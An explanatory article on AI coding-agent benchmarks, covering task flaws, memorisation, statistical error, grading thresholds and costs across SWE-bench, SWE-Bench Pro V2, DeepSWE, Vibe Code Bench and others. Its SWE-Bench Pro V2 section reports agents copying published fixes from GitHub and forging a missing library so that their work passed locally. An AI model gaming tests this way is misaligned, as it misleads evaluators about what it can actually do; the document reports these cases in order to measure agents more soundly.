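In June 2025 the scores were still far apart. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Benchmark* page ranked Claude Sonnet 4 first, with 65.0% of tasks solved at a cost of $1.24 per task attempted, or $1.91 per task solved. OpenAI's o3 solved about 49%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 35.6% and GPT-4o 27.2%.

By February 2026 the best published score was 80.9%, up only six points in six months. OpenAI investigated whether the slow progress was due to the models or the tasks. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. In one task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`. That name is not in the bug report, so a working fix that uses another name fails. In a task from the algebra library sympy, the tests cover three bugs, but only one is in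 the report.

OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could reproduce parts of some tasks or their fixes from memory. The company stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

Later scores make this problem look worse. There are about 82 flawed tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, and OpenAI judged them extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable model. Yet Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, last updated on 1 September 2026, lists seven of 86 models at 95% or better, led by Claude Opus 5 at 97.00%. Opus 5 failed only 15 tasks, so it must have solved at least 67 of the 82. Stronger models may be better at guessing unstated requirements, or they may remember the fixes, and we can't tell which from the score. Vals AI has archived the page and no longer runs the benchmark on new models.

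### Why price looks decisive when scores bunch together

DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run, ranks second on the archived page. It scored 96.40%, 0.6 points or three tasks behind Opus 5.

For two agents with costs per task c₁ and c₂ and pass rates p₁ and p₂, the ratio of their costs per success is

(c₁ / c₂) × (p₂ / p₁).

If two agents' pass rates both lie between 95% and 97%, the ratio of those rates lies between 0.98 and 1.02. Ranking the agents by cost per success is then almost the same as ranking them by price, and an agent at half the price has a much lower cost per success even if it solved slightly fewer tasks. The difference in pass rates still mattered in June 2025, when GPT-4o would have cost 2.4 times as much per success as Claude Sonnet 4 at equal prices.

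The calculation is correct for tasks like those in SWE-bench, but it can be badly wrong for others. In early 2026 MiniMax M2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 were only 2.8 points apart on SWE-bench. But on Vibe Code Bench, Tran and colleagues found that MiniMax passed 14.9% of workflows at $2.20 per application, while Opus passed 57.6% at $8.69. Dividing cost by pass rate gives $14.81 for MiniMax and $15.09 for Opus, so MiniMax's fourfold price advantage almost disappears, and its applications mostly don't work. Part of the gap in pass rates may come from the setup, since MiniMax had to test its applications without seeing the browser screen.

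Results on the harder tasks in SWE-bench Verified gave little indication of this. On the 42 tasks estimated to take one to four hours, Vals AI lists 38% for MiniMax M2.5 and 43% for Opus 4.6 with thinking switched on, a difference of two tasks.

One possible reason is that small differences in reliability compound over a long job. Suppose an application works only if 20 separate parts all work. An agent that gets each part right 97% of the time succeeds in 54% of such jobs, and one that gets each part right 93% of the time succeeds in 23%. A 33-line patch has far fewer parts that can go wrong. Memorised fixes could also have raised the weaker model's score on SWE-bench, but would not help it build a new application.

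### The standard error with 50 and 500 tasks

If an agent solves a share p of n tasks, the standard error of that share is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n).

The standard error estimates how much the measured pass rate typically differs from the rate the agent would get on a very large set of similar tasks.

| Pass rate | SE with 50 tasks | SE with 500 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7.1 points | 2.2 points |
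| 75% | 6.1 points | 1.9 points |
| 97% | 2.4 points | 0.8 points |

Using ten times as many tasks reduces the sampling error in a model's score by a factor of only about 3.2, the square root of ten. The error also shrinks as scores approach 100%, but so do the gaps between models' scores.

For two agents with independent errors, the standard error of the difference is √(SE₁² + SE₂²). For Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, it is 1.1 points, almost twice the 0.6-point gap between their scores. A gap that size would need about 6,800 tasks to reach 1.96 standard errors, the usual threshold for 95% confidence.

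Both models attempted the same 500 tasks, so comparing them only on the tasks where their results differ gives a more sensitive test. DeepSeek solved all 42 of the one-to-four-hour tasks, while Opus 5 missed four. Since Opus 5 failed at least these four tasks that DeepSeek solved but still finished three ahead overall, it must have solved at least seven that DeepSeek failed. A fair coin tossed 11 times gives a split of 7 to 4 or wider 55% of the time, so the ranking is no evidence that Opus 5 is the better model.

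A benchmark with few tasks can still distinguish two models if their scores are far enough apart. MiniMax M2.5 and Opus 4.6 differ by 2.8 points on SWE-bench, which is about one standard error of the difference. On Vibe Code Bench they differ by 42.7 points, or about eight standard errors, although that result is based on only 50 applications.

The formula fails when an agent solves every task. An agent that solves 50 tasks out of 50 gets a standard error of zero, as if its true pass rate were certainly 100%. The Wilson interval, which works better for pass rates near 0% or 100%, runs from 93% to 100% in this case and from 99% to 100% for 500 out of 500.

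### How many tasks a comparison needs

Running every task is expensive, so evaluators are tempted to stop early. In *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, Huang (2026) examined when partial results support the same verdict on a pair of agents as the full set. Huang used finished public results from SWE-bench and two other agent benchmarks, revealing each benchmark's tasks in random orders.

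At each stage, the procedure drew 200 random resamples from the tasks used so far. It rated one agent better only if at most 5% of the resamples gave a different result and the tasks used so far covered every software project in roughly the right proportions. Huang considered a share of the tasks large enough if wrong verdicts were at most 5% in each direction and at most a quarter of the comparisons remained undecided.

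Reaching a verdict between models took 90% of the tasks on SWE-bench Verified, or about 450. On SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task version, 27% of comparisons were still undecided after 95% of the tasks. Verdicts took only 15% of the tasks on AppWorld, where agents operate simulated apps through code, and 25% on the customer-service benchmark tau-bench. After a quarter of the tasks on SWE-bench Verified, 94% of comparisons had no verdict, though the early verdicts were rarely wrong.

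When one agent had to lead another by more than 10 points, SWE-bench Lite needed only 35% of its tasks, but SWE-bench Verified still needed 90%.

Running the cheapest tasks first was not worth the savings. On tau-bench, the cheapest quarter of the tasks cost less than 12% of the full run, but it never covered the three customer-service domains in the required proportions. Verdicts forced after that quarter missed both leads of more than 10 points.

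Huang uses the full benchmark's results as the standard throughout. The study therefore shows how much of SWE-bench an evaluator must run to reproduce its ranking, but does not show whether that ranking would hold on new tasks.

### SWE-Bench Pro V2

When OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which uses the same kind of grading on larger changes in Python, Go and JavaScript or TypeScript projects. SWE-Bench Pro also approached saturation quickly. OpenAI later reported that frontier models' scores on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

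*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reviewed all 731 tasks, repaired 391 and discarded 89, leaving 642. The most common defects, in 247 tasks, were in the grading setup. For example, some scripts ran a project's entire test suite, so a crash in an unrelated part could fail a correct patch. In another 141 tasks, the tests required something that the instructions never stated. In one of these, from the security scanner vuls, the tests required the application name "Sample", but the instructions led agents to report "Sample.app". No agent had solved it. After the engineers added an instruction to remove the suffix, all five systems tested on it succeeded.

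The engineers corrected instructions but never changed a test to match them. For each correction from the task audits, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the developers' fix had to solve the task using only the new instructions. The correction stayed only if that solution passed the hidden tests.

V2 also makes cheating harder. When agents could use the internet freely, one frontier model solved 351 tasks while copying the published fix from GitHub word for word, and it passed only 237 of them once the researchers blocked the site. In V2, the agent's container can connect only to the model, and the project history no longer contains the fix. The evaluation harness then applies the agent's patch to a fresh copy of the project and grades it there. Some agents that couldn't download a software library had forged one, and their work passed in their own containers but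 failed in the clean ones. A model could still reproduce a fix from its training data, since all the fixes are older than the models.

Each run has a time limit of 3,000 seconds, after which the harness grades whatever patch exists. The limit particularly affected Gemini 3.8 Flash, which reached it in 78 runs, though 65 of those still passed.

| Model and harness | All 642 tasks (95% Wilson interval) | 51 hard tasks |
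|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 99.4% (98.4–99.8) | 98.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Code | 99.1% (98.0–99.6) | 92.2% |
| Kimi K3, mini-swe-agent | 97.5% (96.0–98.5) | 88.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Codex | 96.9% (95.2–98.0) | 90.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, mini-swe-agent | 94.9% (92.9–96.3) | 58.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, mini-swe-agent | 87.2% (84.4–89.6) | 52.9% |

Cleaning the tasks pushed the best scores even closer to 100%, so Dan and colleagues used a separate set of 51 hard tasks to spread the scores out again. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash are two points apart on the full set, but Astra solved 46 of the hard tasks and Gemini solved 30, a gap of about four standard errors. The spread is partly a result of task selection, because the researchers chose tasks that at least two of five model families had failed, which favors low scores for the weaker models. The hard set also does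 not separate the top four systems from one another.

The average cost per task was $2.30 for Astra, $3 for Gemini and $2.90 across the Claude Code runs. Astra was also more accurate than Gemini, so its cost per success was lower too, at $2.37 against $3.16. The difference is probably larger on the hard tasks, but the published averages cover the full set and don't report hard tasks separately.

### DeepSWE

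The company Datacurve wrote new tasks for its DeepSWE benchmark. According to Epoch AI, a research group that republishes the results, DeepSWE has 113 tasks set in 91 open-source projects and five programming languages. Nobody submitted the tasks' solutions to those projects, so an agent can't find them in a project's public history. The reference solutions average 668 lines, compared with 120 in SWE-Bench Pro by Datacurve's count.

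Each task has a hand-written verifier that checks the program's behavior and accepts any implementation that behaves correctly, so a fix like the one in the pylint task would not fail because of a function's name. But *Auditing DeepSWE* reports that in the first version, four of the 113 reference solutions failed their own verifiers. In June 2026 Datacurve released version 1.1, which grades in a clean environment and removes some unreliable tests. According to the DeepSWE (2026) release note, the models' ranking barely changed.

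Every configuration on the public DeepSWE leaderboard runs in the same harness, mini-swe-agent, and attempts each task four times. On 20 June 2026, Claude Fable 5 scored 70% (±4 points) at $21.63 per task, and GPT-5.5 scored 67% (±6 points) at $7.23 per task. The cost per solved task was $30.90 for Fable and $10.79 for GPT-5.5. If the three-point difference is real, switching from GPT-5.5 to Fable would cost $480 for each additional solved task, but the two score ranges overlap, so the difference may be due to chance.

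The margins on the leaderboard cover only the variation between repeated runs. They leave out the variation from which 113 tasks Datacurve wrote, which adds a standard error of about 4 points at a 70% pass rate. More runs of the same tasks would not reduce this error. Some of it cancels when two models attempt the same tasks, but it matters when predicting how a model will do on different work.

VentureBeat (2026) reported in May that cost per run varied tenfold across the agents but was not strongly linked to pass rate. It also reported that GPT-5.4 solved 56% of the tasks for $3.30 each.

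DeepSWE scores still have room to rise. In late 2026, LLM Reference's *DeepSWE 1.1* page lists 32 results, from 42.2% to 79.0%. Meta itself reported the highest score, for Muse Wonder Full, with no harness recorded, so it isn't directly comparable with the public leaderboard.

### FeatureBench

Zhou and colleagues created larger tasks by removing features from existing projects. They ran the tests for each feature and recorded which functions the program called. They then deleted the functions that only this feature needed and kept those that the project's other tests also used. The stripped project had to fail the feature's tests and pass the others, and putting the code back had to make every test pass. This produced 200 tasks from 24 Python projects. In the tasks that extend an existing project, the deleted code averages 790 lines across 16 files.

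FeatureBench reports both the share of tasks that an agent solves completely and the average share of fail-to-pass tests that it passes. In its results for models from late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code solved 22 tasks (11.0%) but passed 43.3% of the tests on average. GPT-5.1-Codex in Codex solved more tasks, 25 (12.5%), but passed fewer tests, 41.7%. The difference of three solved tasks could easily be due to chance.

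Scores can bunch at the bottom of a scale as well as at the top. The seven configurations that Zhou and colleagues tested solved between 3.5% and 12.5% of tasks and passed between 24.6% and 45.5% of tests. The share of tests passed therefore shows differences that are not visible in the share of tasks solved, which is the stricter measure. The solution to an unsolved task may also be missing only a small part. On a random subset of 30 tasks, GPT-5.1-Codex solved 20.0% without seeing the tests and 63.3% when it could see them.

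FeatureBench measures cost in tokens. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code used an average of 7.5 million input tokens per task, and GPT-5.1-Codex used 6.3 million. At the round prices in the earlier caching example, 7.5 million input tokens would cost $22.50 without caching and about $3 with 96% of them cached.

Zhou and colleagues offer the 30-task subset as a cheaper alternative and consider it representative because the models rank similarly on it and on the full 200 tasks. But it is too small to separate the leaders, because three configurations solved six tasks each. All seven configurations also scored higher on the subset than on the full set, most by a wide margin, so the randomly drawn tasks are probably easier.

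## Vibe Code Bench and the grading of whole web applications

Vibe Code Bench gives the agent only a description of less than a page, whereas FeatureBench gives it an existing project. Without existing code, there are no developers' tests to reuse, so Vals AI, the company behind the benchmark, has a second AI agent use the finished application to check whether it works. This second agent often cost more to run than the agent that built the application.

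### From a one-page description to a running application

The benchmark has 100 application specifications, split evenly into a validation set and a test set. Tran and colleagues compute the published scores from the test set. Of the 100 applications, 24 are things people might build for themselves, such as a habit tracker, 45 are products that someone starting a business might build, and 31 are internal company tools, such as a system for approving purchases.

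GPT-5 drafted each specification and its tests, and two product managers edited them. The tests may cover only features that the specification mentions or that a qualified engineer would consider clearly implied. Krishnan (2025) writes in *Behind the Scenes of Vibe Code Bench* that the specification is meant to let independent developers build an application that passes every test. This addresses a problem OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified, where hidden tests required names that did not appear in the bug report.

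Each agent works in its own container with a terminal, a browser and three services. Supabase provides the database, user accounts and file storage. Stripe, in test mode, handles payments, and MailHog catches outgoing email so the tester can read it. The agent gets the addresses and passwords but has to connect the services itself, and it is instructed not to fake payments or emails. Of the benchmark's applications, 28 need payments, email or both.

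The instructions also prescribe the technology, mainly the React library for the interface and Supabase for the backend. A non-technical customer would not specify these tools, but Tran and colleagues found that applications built with freely chosen tools varied too much to test consistently.

Vals AI first planned to cap the number of turns in addition to the five-hour limit, but Krishnan explains that it dropped the cap because some commercial agents don't show how many turns they take. In early runs, some agents were still adding features when time ran out and had not prepared the application to start, so they scored zero. Vals AI now warns agents when 30 minutes remain. GPT-5 sometimes wasted the whole five hours on a command that never finishes.

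### One workflow from steps to score

The browser agent, called Browser Use, follows written workflows that each cover one part of the application. Each workflow is divided into substeps, which the agent marks as passed or failed. The full benchmark has 964 workflows and 10,131 substeps. The test set has 473 workflows and 5,136 substeps, or about nine workflows per application and 11 substeps per workflow.

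Tran and colleagues publish one complete example, a small social network called Zeeter. Members write posts of up to 280 characters, follow each other, and see notifications when someone likes or comments on a post. One of Zeeter's ten workflows tests likes, comments and notifications in 11 substeps:

1. The browser agent signs up as a first member, publishes a post and signs out (substeps 1 to 3).
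2. It signs up as a second member and finds the post on the first member's profile (4 and 5).
3. It likes the post, comments on it and checks that the comment appears (6 to 8).
4. It signs out, signs back in as the first member and checks that both the like and the comment appear under notifications (9 to 11).

Until November 2026, a workflow passed if at least 90% of its substeps passed. If Zeeter never sends a notification, only the last of the workflow's 11 substeps fails. The workflow still passes with 90.9%, even though notifications are part of what it is meant to test.

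With a 90% threshold, a workflow with fewer than ten substeps fails if any substep fails, because eight out of nine is only 89%. Zeeter's search workflow has seven substeps, so one failed search fails the whole workflow. Three of Zeeter's ten workflows have ten or more substeps, so each can pass with one failure, even if the failure is in the last substep, which checks an important result. If the notifications page opened but was always empty, and the button that sorts posts by popularity did nothing, Zeeter would still pass all ten workflows. With a 100% threshold, it would pass seven.

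An application's score is the share of its workflows that pass, and a model's score is the average over the 50 applications. An application with six workflows therefore counts as much as one with 23.

### The March 2026 results

Tran and colleagues tested 16 models in a modified version of the OpenHands harness. The table shows ten of them. The costs include caching discounts and cover building the application but not checking it.

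| Model | Workflows passed | Cost per application | Time per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 61.8% | $11.91 | 76 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.6% | $8.69 | 21 min |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 51.5% | $5.91 | 26 min |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 37.9% | $4.15 | 32 min |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.0% | $3.83 | 20 min |
| GLM-5 | 23.4% | $40.27 | 224 min |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 20.2% | $0.94 | 13 min |
| Kimi K2.5 | 17.5% | $0.88 | 43 min |
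| GPT-5 Mini | 14.2% | $0.25 | 12 min |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.2% | $0.21 | 9 min |

GLM-5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was by far the most expensive. Gemini 3 Flash did about as well, given standard errors of four points on both scores, for a forty-third of the price. GLM-5 was expensive because it used so many tokens. According to the leaderboard that Tran and colleagues maintain, it used 39 million per application, ten times as many as GPT-5.3-Codex, though its average price per token was about a third as high.

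Extra spending raised scores less at the top of the table. GPT-5.3-Codex cost twice as much as Sonnet 4.6 and scored ten points higher, while Sonnet 4.6 cost $1.76 more than GPT-5.2-Codex and scored almost 14 points higher.

#### Applications that score zero

Applications from the best models mostly scored near the two ends of the scale. Few were a little more than half finished, even though a score of 60% suggests that. Among the applications from the five most accurate models, 12.8% passed no workflows and 8.8% passed all of them. Among those from the five least accurate models, 73.2% passed none. Better models scored higher mainly because they produced fewer complete failures.

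Most of the applications that scored zero did start. Only 14.0% of the bottom five models' applications failed to launch, and none of the top five's did. A running application can still fail every workflow. In Zeeter, for example, all ten workflows require the browser agent to sign up before it can test anything else, so an application with a broken sign-up form fails all ten even if the rest of its code is good.

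Tran and colleagues sorted the failed workflows of applications that started by type of failure. In 46.7% of these workflows, the application lacked a feature described in the specification, and in 20.4% the problem was with accounts or login. In another 14.8%, the application blocked something it should have allowed, most often because of mistakes in the database rules that determine who may read or change each record. A non-technical customer would find these access rule mistakes very hard to diagnose, though they would easily notice a missing feature.

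#### Payments and email

The average model passed 34.2% of workflows on the 37 test applications that need neither payments nor email, and 13.5% on the seven that need both. GPT-5.3-Codex fell from 71.3% to 29.6%, and Claude Opus 4.6 from 63.6% to 41.6%.

These features are hard because several systems have to stay consistent. After a customer pays on Stripe's page, the application has to check with Stripe that the payment went through, update its own database and perhaps send a receipt. Some of the drop may have other causes. Applications with payments and email may also be larger and have more kinds of users, and models did worse on company tools in general (18.6% on average, against 43.0% for personal applications). Seven applications are too few to conclude that Opus handles payments better than GPT-5.3-Codex.

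#### Agents that test their own work

Models that opened their own applications in a browser more often also scored higher. Across the 16 models, browser calls per application had a correlation of 0.72 with accuracy, which did not change when Tran and colleagues controlled for how long each model worked. The number of file edits had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.09).

With 16 models, a 95% confidence interval for that correlation runs from about 0.35 to 0.90, so the relationship is probably real but its strength is uncertain. The correlation is also weak evidence that testing improves the applications. Every model had the same emphatic instruction to test before submitting, so a model that tests more may simply be better at following instructions, which would also help it build the right features. Causation could also run the other way, because a model has little to browse when its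 application won't start.

Tran and colleagues use self-testing to explain why GPT-5.2 scored 53.5% and the related GPT-5.2-Codex 37.9%. GPT-5.2 made 26.4 browser calls per application, compared with 9.4 for GPT-5.2-Codex. But GPT-5.2 also ran at a higher reasoning setting and cost more than four times as much. In a separate test on 20 applications, higher reasoning effort improved the results of the GPT model and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The higher setting could account for part of the gap between the two GPT-5.2 models.

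Another experiment, also on 20 applications, comes closer to testing the cause by removing the models' ability to see the page. GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro got worse, while Claude Opus 4.6 hardly changed. Seeing the page helps some models, but a direct test would have to vary how often the same model checks its work and keep everything else fixed.

### How far to trust the browser agent

In the comparison with human testers mentioned earlier, which covered 1,401 substeps, the evaluator models' agreement with the testers was 86.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 86.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 84.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.2 reached only 36.1%, although it was one of the better models at building applications.

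Tossing a coin for each substep would give 50% agreement on average, so GPT-5.2's errors must have been mostly in one direction. It may have stopped early on many workflows and marked the remaining substeps as failed, which would also fit its cost of $0.09 per workflow, compared with $1.48 for Sonnet 4.6. Whatever the reason, choosing the evaluator by price would have substantially changed what the benchmark measured.

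The 86% agreement may be less impressive than it sounds. If people pass 80% of substeps, an evaluator that passes every substep agrees with them 80% of the time, and Tran and colleagues don't report how many substeps the people passed. The figure also describes single substeps, while the score depends on whole workflows. If disagreements fell at random, only a fifth of 11-step workflows would have none (0.864^11 ≈ 0.20). In practice they probably cluster, because a dispute about whether sign-up worked affects every later substep.

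Krishnan writes that the browser agent was often more persistent than human testers and found features they had missed. Vals AI based the 90% bar on how often human testers agreed with each other, so the bar was partly an allowance for testing errors. The allowance also covered real faults, so an application without notifications could benefit from it.

The study also pooled applications built by Gemini, GPT and Claude models, so it does not show whether Claude Sonnet 4.5, the evaluator Vals AI chose, graded applications from other Claude models more leniently.

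#### Luck in building and luck in grading

A second experiment measured how much scores change by chance. For each of six specifications, three models built the application five times, and the evaluator graded each version once to show how much the builder varies. Tran and colleagues then measured how much the evaluator varies by having it grade one fixed set of applications per model five times.

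| Model that built the applications | Standard error, repeated building | Standard error, repeated grading | Share of variance from building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.5 points | 1.0 points | 92.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.0 points | 1.2 points | 92.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.0 points | 3.0 points | 73.5% |

The shares are a little too high because the first column includes some noise from grading each newly built application. Subtracting that noise leaves about 64% for Sonnet and 91% to 92% for the other two, so most of the variation still comes from what the model happens to build.

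The size of that variation is clearest with Gemini, which averaged 19.4% over five rounds of building but 37.6% on the six applications that Tran and colleagues kept for repeated grading. Judged on those six alone, Gemini would have seemed almost twice as good. A score based on 50 applications varies much less, but a customer who asks for one application could get a result far from the average.

Grading can also be consistent but wrong, since an evaluator that makes the same mistake every time has no variance. This experiment therefore can't replace the comparison with people.

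### What it costs to check an application

Checking an application under the original procedure cost $10 to $20, which Krishnan notes was often more than it cost to build. GPT-5 Mini built an application for 25 cents, so checking it cost at least 40 times as much. At those prices, grading one model's 50 applications costs $500 to $1,000. Grading all 129 configurations on the November 2026 leaderboard would cost between $65,000 and $129,000, compared with about $40,000 for the whole Holistic Agent Leaderboard.

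Vals AI now checks an application for about $2. The price of a check matters to developers as well as evaluators, because someone has to check an application before relying on it. GPT-5.3-Codex cost $11.91 per application and GPT-5 Mini cost $0.25, a ratio of about 48 to one. If the developer also pays $15 for a check, the totals are $26.91 and $15.25, and the ratio is less than two to one. With a $2 check, they are $13.91 and $2.25, or about six to one. Cheaper checks therefore make inexpensive models more useful, because a developer can afford to build several versions and keep the best.

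But even a $2 check costs more than building the application with the cheapest current models, one of which costs about five cents per application. Published costs per task don't include the cost of checking.

### The November 2026 regrade

By 11 November 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex had dropped from first to 63rd place on the leaderboard. Tran and colleagues listed Claude Fable 5.2 first at 93.8%, followed by Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 92.4% and Gemini 4 Argon at 91.9%. The March results used the same version of the benchmark, so the top scores can be fairly compared, and they show a rise of 32 points in eight months. Seven configurations scored above 90%, all within four points of each other, and 35 scored above 80%.

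Later that month, Vals AI graded the applications again. It used a new browser agent, added a second judge and raised the pass threshold from 90% to 100% of substeps. No model wrote any new code, so any change in a model's score comes from the grading.

The higher bar can only lower a score, and the size of the drop depends on how a model's faults are spread. An application that has no faults or already scored zero loses nothing. Scores can fall most for models that finish nearly everything but leave one small fault in many long workflows. Grok 4.1 Fast could lose at most 1.2 points, which was its entire score. Two models with old scores of 85% could end up far apart if one left out some features but completed the workflows for the rest, while the other built every feature with a flaw in each.

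A calculation shows why a strict bar helps separate good models. Suppose a workflow has 11 substeps and each works independently with probability q. Under the 100% bar, the chance of passing is q^11. Under the 90% bar, which allows one failure, it is q^11 + 11q^10(1 − q).

| Chance that a substep works | Passes at 90% bar | Passes at 100% bar |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 89.8% | 56.9% |
| 97% | 95.9% | 71.5% |
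| 99% | 99.5% | 89.5% |

Models with 97% and 99% reliability are less than four points apart under the old threshold and 18 points apart under the new one. The real difference would be smaller because faults cluster and many workflows have fewer than ten substeps, for which the two thresholds are equivalent.

The strict bar also makes the evaluator's mistakes matter more. A single wrong "fail" on a substep now fails the whole workflow, whereas a long workflow could still pass with one under the old bar. An evaluator that disagreed with people on 14% of substeps would be hard to use with a 100% bar, which is a good reason to improve the browser agent and add a second judge at the same time.

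Because all three changed together, a model's total gain or loss doesn't show how much of its old score came from the lenient bar. A better browser agent might find a button that the old one missed and raise a score, or notice a fault that the old one overlooked and lower it. The second judge could also raise or lower scores. To isolate the effect of the bar, Vals AI would need to apply both bars to the same substep verdicts, which would require no further testing. Scores from before and after the regrade also don't belong in the same ranking, even though they describe the same applications.

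### ViBench and its stricter count

Replit, which sells an agent for building applications, created a similar benchmark, *ViBench*, with the investment firm Georgian (Zhong, Vaezipoor and colleagues, 2026). Its tasks are derived from 15 applications that Replit's users had built. The specifications don't require any particular technology, and the evaluator again uses the application from outside.

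ViBench counts an application as a success only if it is fully correct. In the first results, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 46% of attempts and GPT-5.2 in 42%, while no open-weight model exceeded 12%. On Vibe Code Bench, the five best models, including these two, produced perfect applications less than 9% of the time. ViBench's tasks were therefore probably easier, or its checks less thorough. Some ViBench tasks also require only adding a feature to an existing application.

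In those extension tasks, models did better when extending a clean reference application than when building one from nothing. But seven of the nine models did worse when extending their own earlier code than when extending the reference version, and complete failures became much more common. Vibe Code Bench grades only the first delivery, so it can't detect this problem. A customer who plans to keep adding features would soon run into it, and neither score measures whether working code is maintainable.

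ViBench's evaluator writes and runs short browser-control code, then checks the result before choosing its next step. Zhong and colleagues report that it agreed with human experts on 99% of 1,082 substeps, compared with 86% for Vibe Code Bench's original evaluator. At 99% agreement, about 90% of 11-step workflows would contain no disputed substep. But the two studies used different applications and instructions, so some of the improvement may come from substeps that are easier to judge.

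Scores rose quickly here too. Vaezipoor reports in *Vibe Check* that by May 2026 Claude Opus 4.8 passed 87.8% and GPT-5.5 passed 86.5% on a set of 24 applications built from scratch. The first results mixed building applications with extending them, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable. On Vibe Code Bench, the same two models in OpenHands scored 82.7% and 69.9% before the regrade, a gap of 12.8 points compared with 1.3 in *Vibe Check*.

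Replit and Georgian both have a commercial interest in the results. Vaezipoor, who works at Georgian, writes that Replit runs ViBench about ten times a week to decide what goes into its product, and that Georgian led a $400 million investment in Replit in March 2026. Replit's president Michele Catasta, who is also one of the paper's authors, presents the benchmark as part of the process behind that product in Anthropic's recorded talk *Evaluating and improving Replit Agent at scale* (2026).

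Replit relies on ViBench for its own decisions, so it has a reason to make the benchmark predict real use. But the tasks reflect what Replit's customers build, and ViBench is not a neutral basis for choosing between Replit and a competitor. The benchmark is open source, so outsiders can at least inspect the tasks and rerun them.

### OpenHarmony Bench and applications that build but do not work

The two web benchmarks leave out mobile applications. *OpenHarmony Bench* (2026), from Huawei, Beihang University and Fudan University, covers applications for OpenHarmony, an open-source operating system. An agent receives a working application and has to change it. The 153 tasks are 32 short feature requests, 50 longer specifications and 71 bug reports.

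To grade an application, the evaluation harness first builds its source code into an installable program. It then installs the program on a simulated phone and runs hidden scripts that tap buttons and check what appears. A task counts only if the application builds and every check passes. Eight models, all from Chinese companies, attempted the full set three times in the same harness, DevEco Code.

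Between 94.8% and 100% of the applications built successfully, depending on the model, but only 48.4% to 58.4% of the tasks were complete. For example, every application DeepSeek V4 Pro delivered built successfully, but the model completed only 52.1% of the tasks.

The feedback the agents received explains some of this gap. Only 59% to 88% of applications built successfully on the first attempt. The harness then showed the agent the error messages and allowed up to five rounds of repairs, after which almost all of them built. The agents never saw the results of the behaviour checks, so they could fix faults that the build tools reported, but a send button that did nothing produced no error message. This fits the link between self-testing and accuracy on Vibe Code Bench, though neither result proves that more testing would have fixed the remaining tasks.

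The longer specifications had the lowest completion rates, with no model above 35%. All-or-nothing scoring is partly responsible. These tasks average 2.8 checks each, and if the checks were independent, a model that passed 69% of them would complete about 35% of the tasks. The longer specifications also required larger changes, with a typical reference solution touching 12 files and 490 lines, compared with two files and 83 lines for a bug report.

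Some failures may be due to the tests. The researchers confirmed that each check fails on the original application and passes on their own solution, so each check accepts one correct answer. But like other scripted tests, it could reject a valid design with a different layout.

*OpenHarmony Bench* reports token use and time, but not dollar prices. GLM-5.2 completed the most tasks, 58.4%, using 2.57 million tokens and 32 minutes per task. Kimi K3 completed 57.3%, using 1.02 million tokens and 11 minutes per task. Its three runs ranged from 53.6% to 62.1%, so the order of the two could easily change. MiniMax-M3 used the most tokens, 3.69 million per task, and completed the fewest tasks.

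## The Artificial Analysis index and what goes into a cost per task

The OpenHarmony researchers published token counts but no prices. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, converts tokens into dollars and publishes an average cost beside every score in its Coding Agent Index. To calculate both, the company has to combine results from different kinds of tasks, choose a price for each token and decide how to score an attempt that a safety filter cuts short. Any of these decisions can change the ranking, even if the agents' work stays the same.

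### Three benchmarks with equal weight

Version 2.1 of the index dates from November 2026 and has 322 tasks. Each agent attempts every task three times, for 966 attempts. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* lists three component benchmarks.

FrontierCode-AA 2.0 is Artificial Analysis's version of a private benchmark from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. It has 132 tasks in real open-source projects and grades whether a maintainer would merge the agent's change. The average score is not a pass rate, because an attempt that passes the blocking checks can score anywhere from 70% to 100%. An agent could average 46% by passing those checks in 46% of attempts and always getting full marks, or by passing them in 66% and always getting the minimum.

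Terminal-Bench 4.1 has 66 tasks that agents carry out through a terminal. The tasks cover software engineering, machine learning, scientific computing, security and system administration, including "payments-pipeline-fix", "uefi-bootkit" and "medical-claims-processing". A test suite marks each attempt as a pass or a fail.

SWE-Atlas-QnA-AA has 124 questions, written by the data company Scale AI, about how existing code behaves. The agent has to trace the code and explain it, and it fails if it changes any tracked file in the project. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna checks each explanation against a rubric for that question. The rubrics average 10.5 criteria each (1,306 in total), and an answer passes only if it meets every criterion in its rubric. If the criteria were independent, an agent that met each one 95% of the time would pass about 58% of the questions.

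Luna votes five times on each criterion, which reduces the effect of a random misreading. Repeated votes can't correct a consistent misreading, but clearer wording might, and Artificial Analysis reworded 127 criteria to make the verdicts more consistent. This benchmark, which makes up a third of the index, grades an explanation instead of a working program, so it does not measure functional accuracy.

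To calculate the index, the company averages the three attempts at each task, then the tasks in each benchmark, and finally the three benchmark scores. One more terminal task, solved in all three attempts, adds 0.51 points to the index. One more FrontierCode task with full marks adds 0.25. Two hypothetical agents show the effect:

| Agent | FrontierCode (132 tasks) | Terminal-Bench (66) | SWE-Atlas (124) | Index | Average over all 322 tasks |
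|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 40% | 70% | 50% | 53.3 | 50.0 |
| Y | 60% | 40% | 50% | 50.0 | 52.0 |

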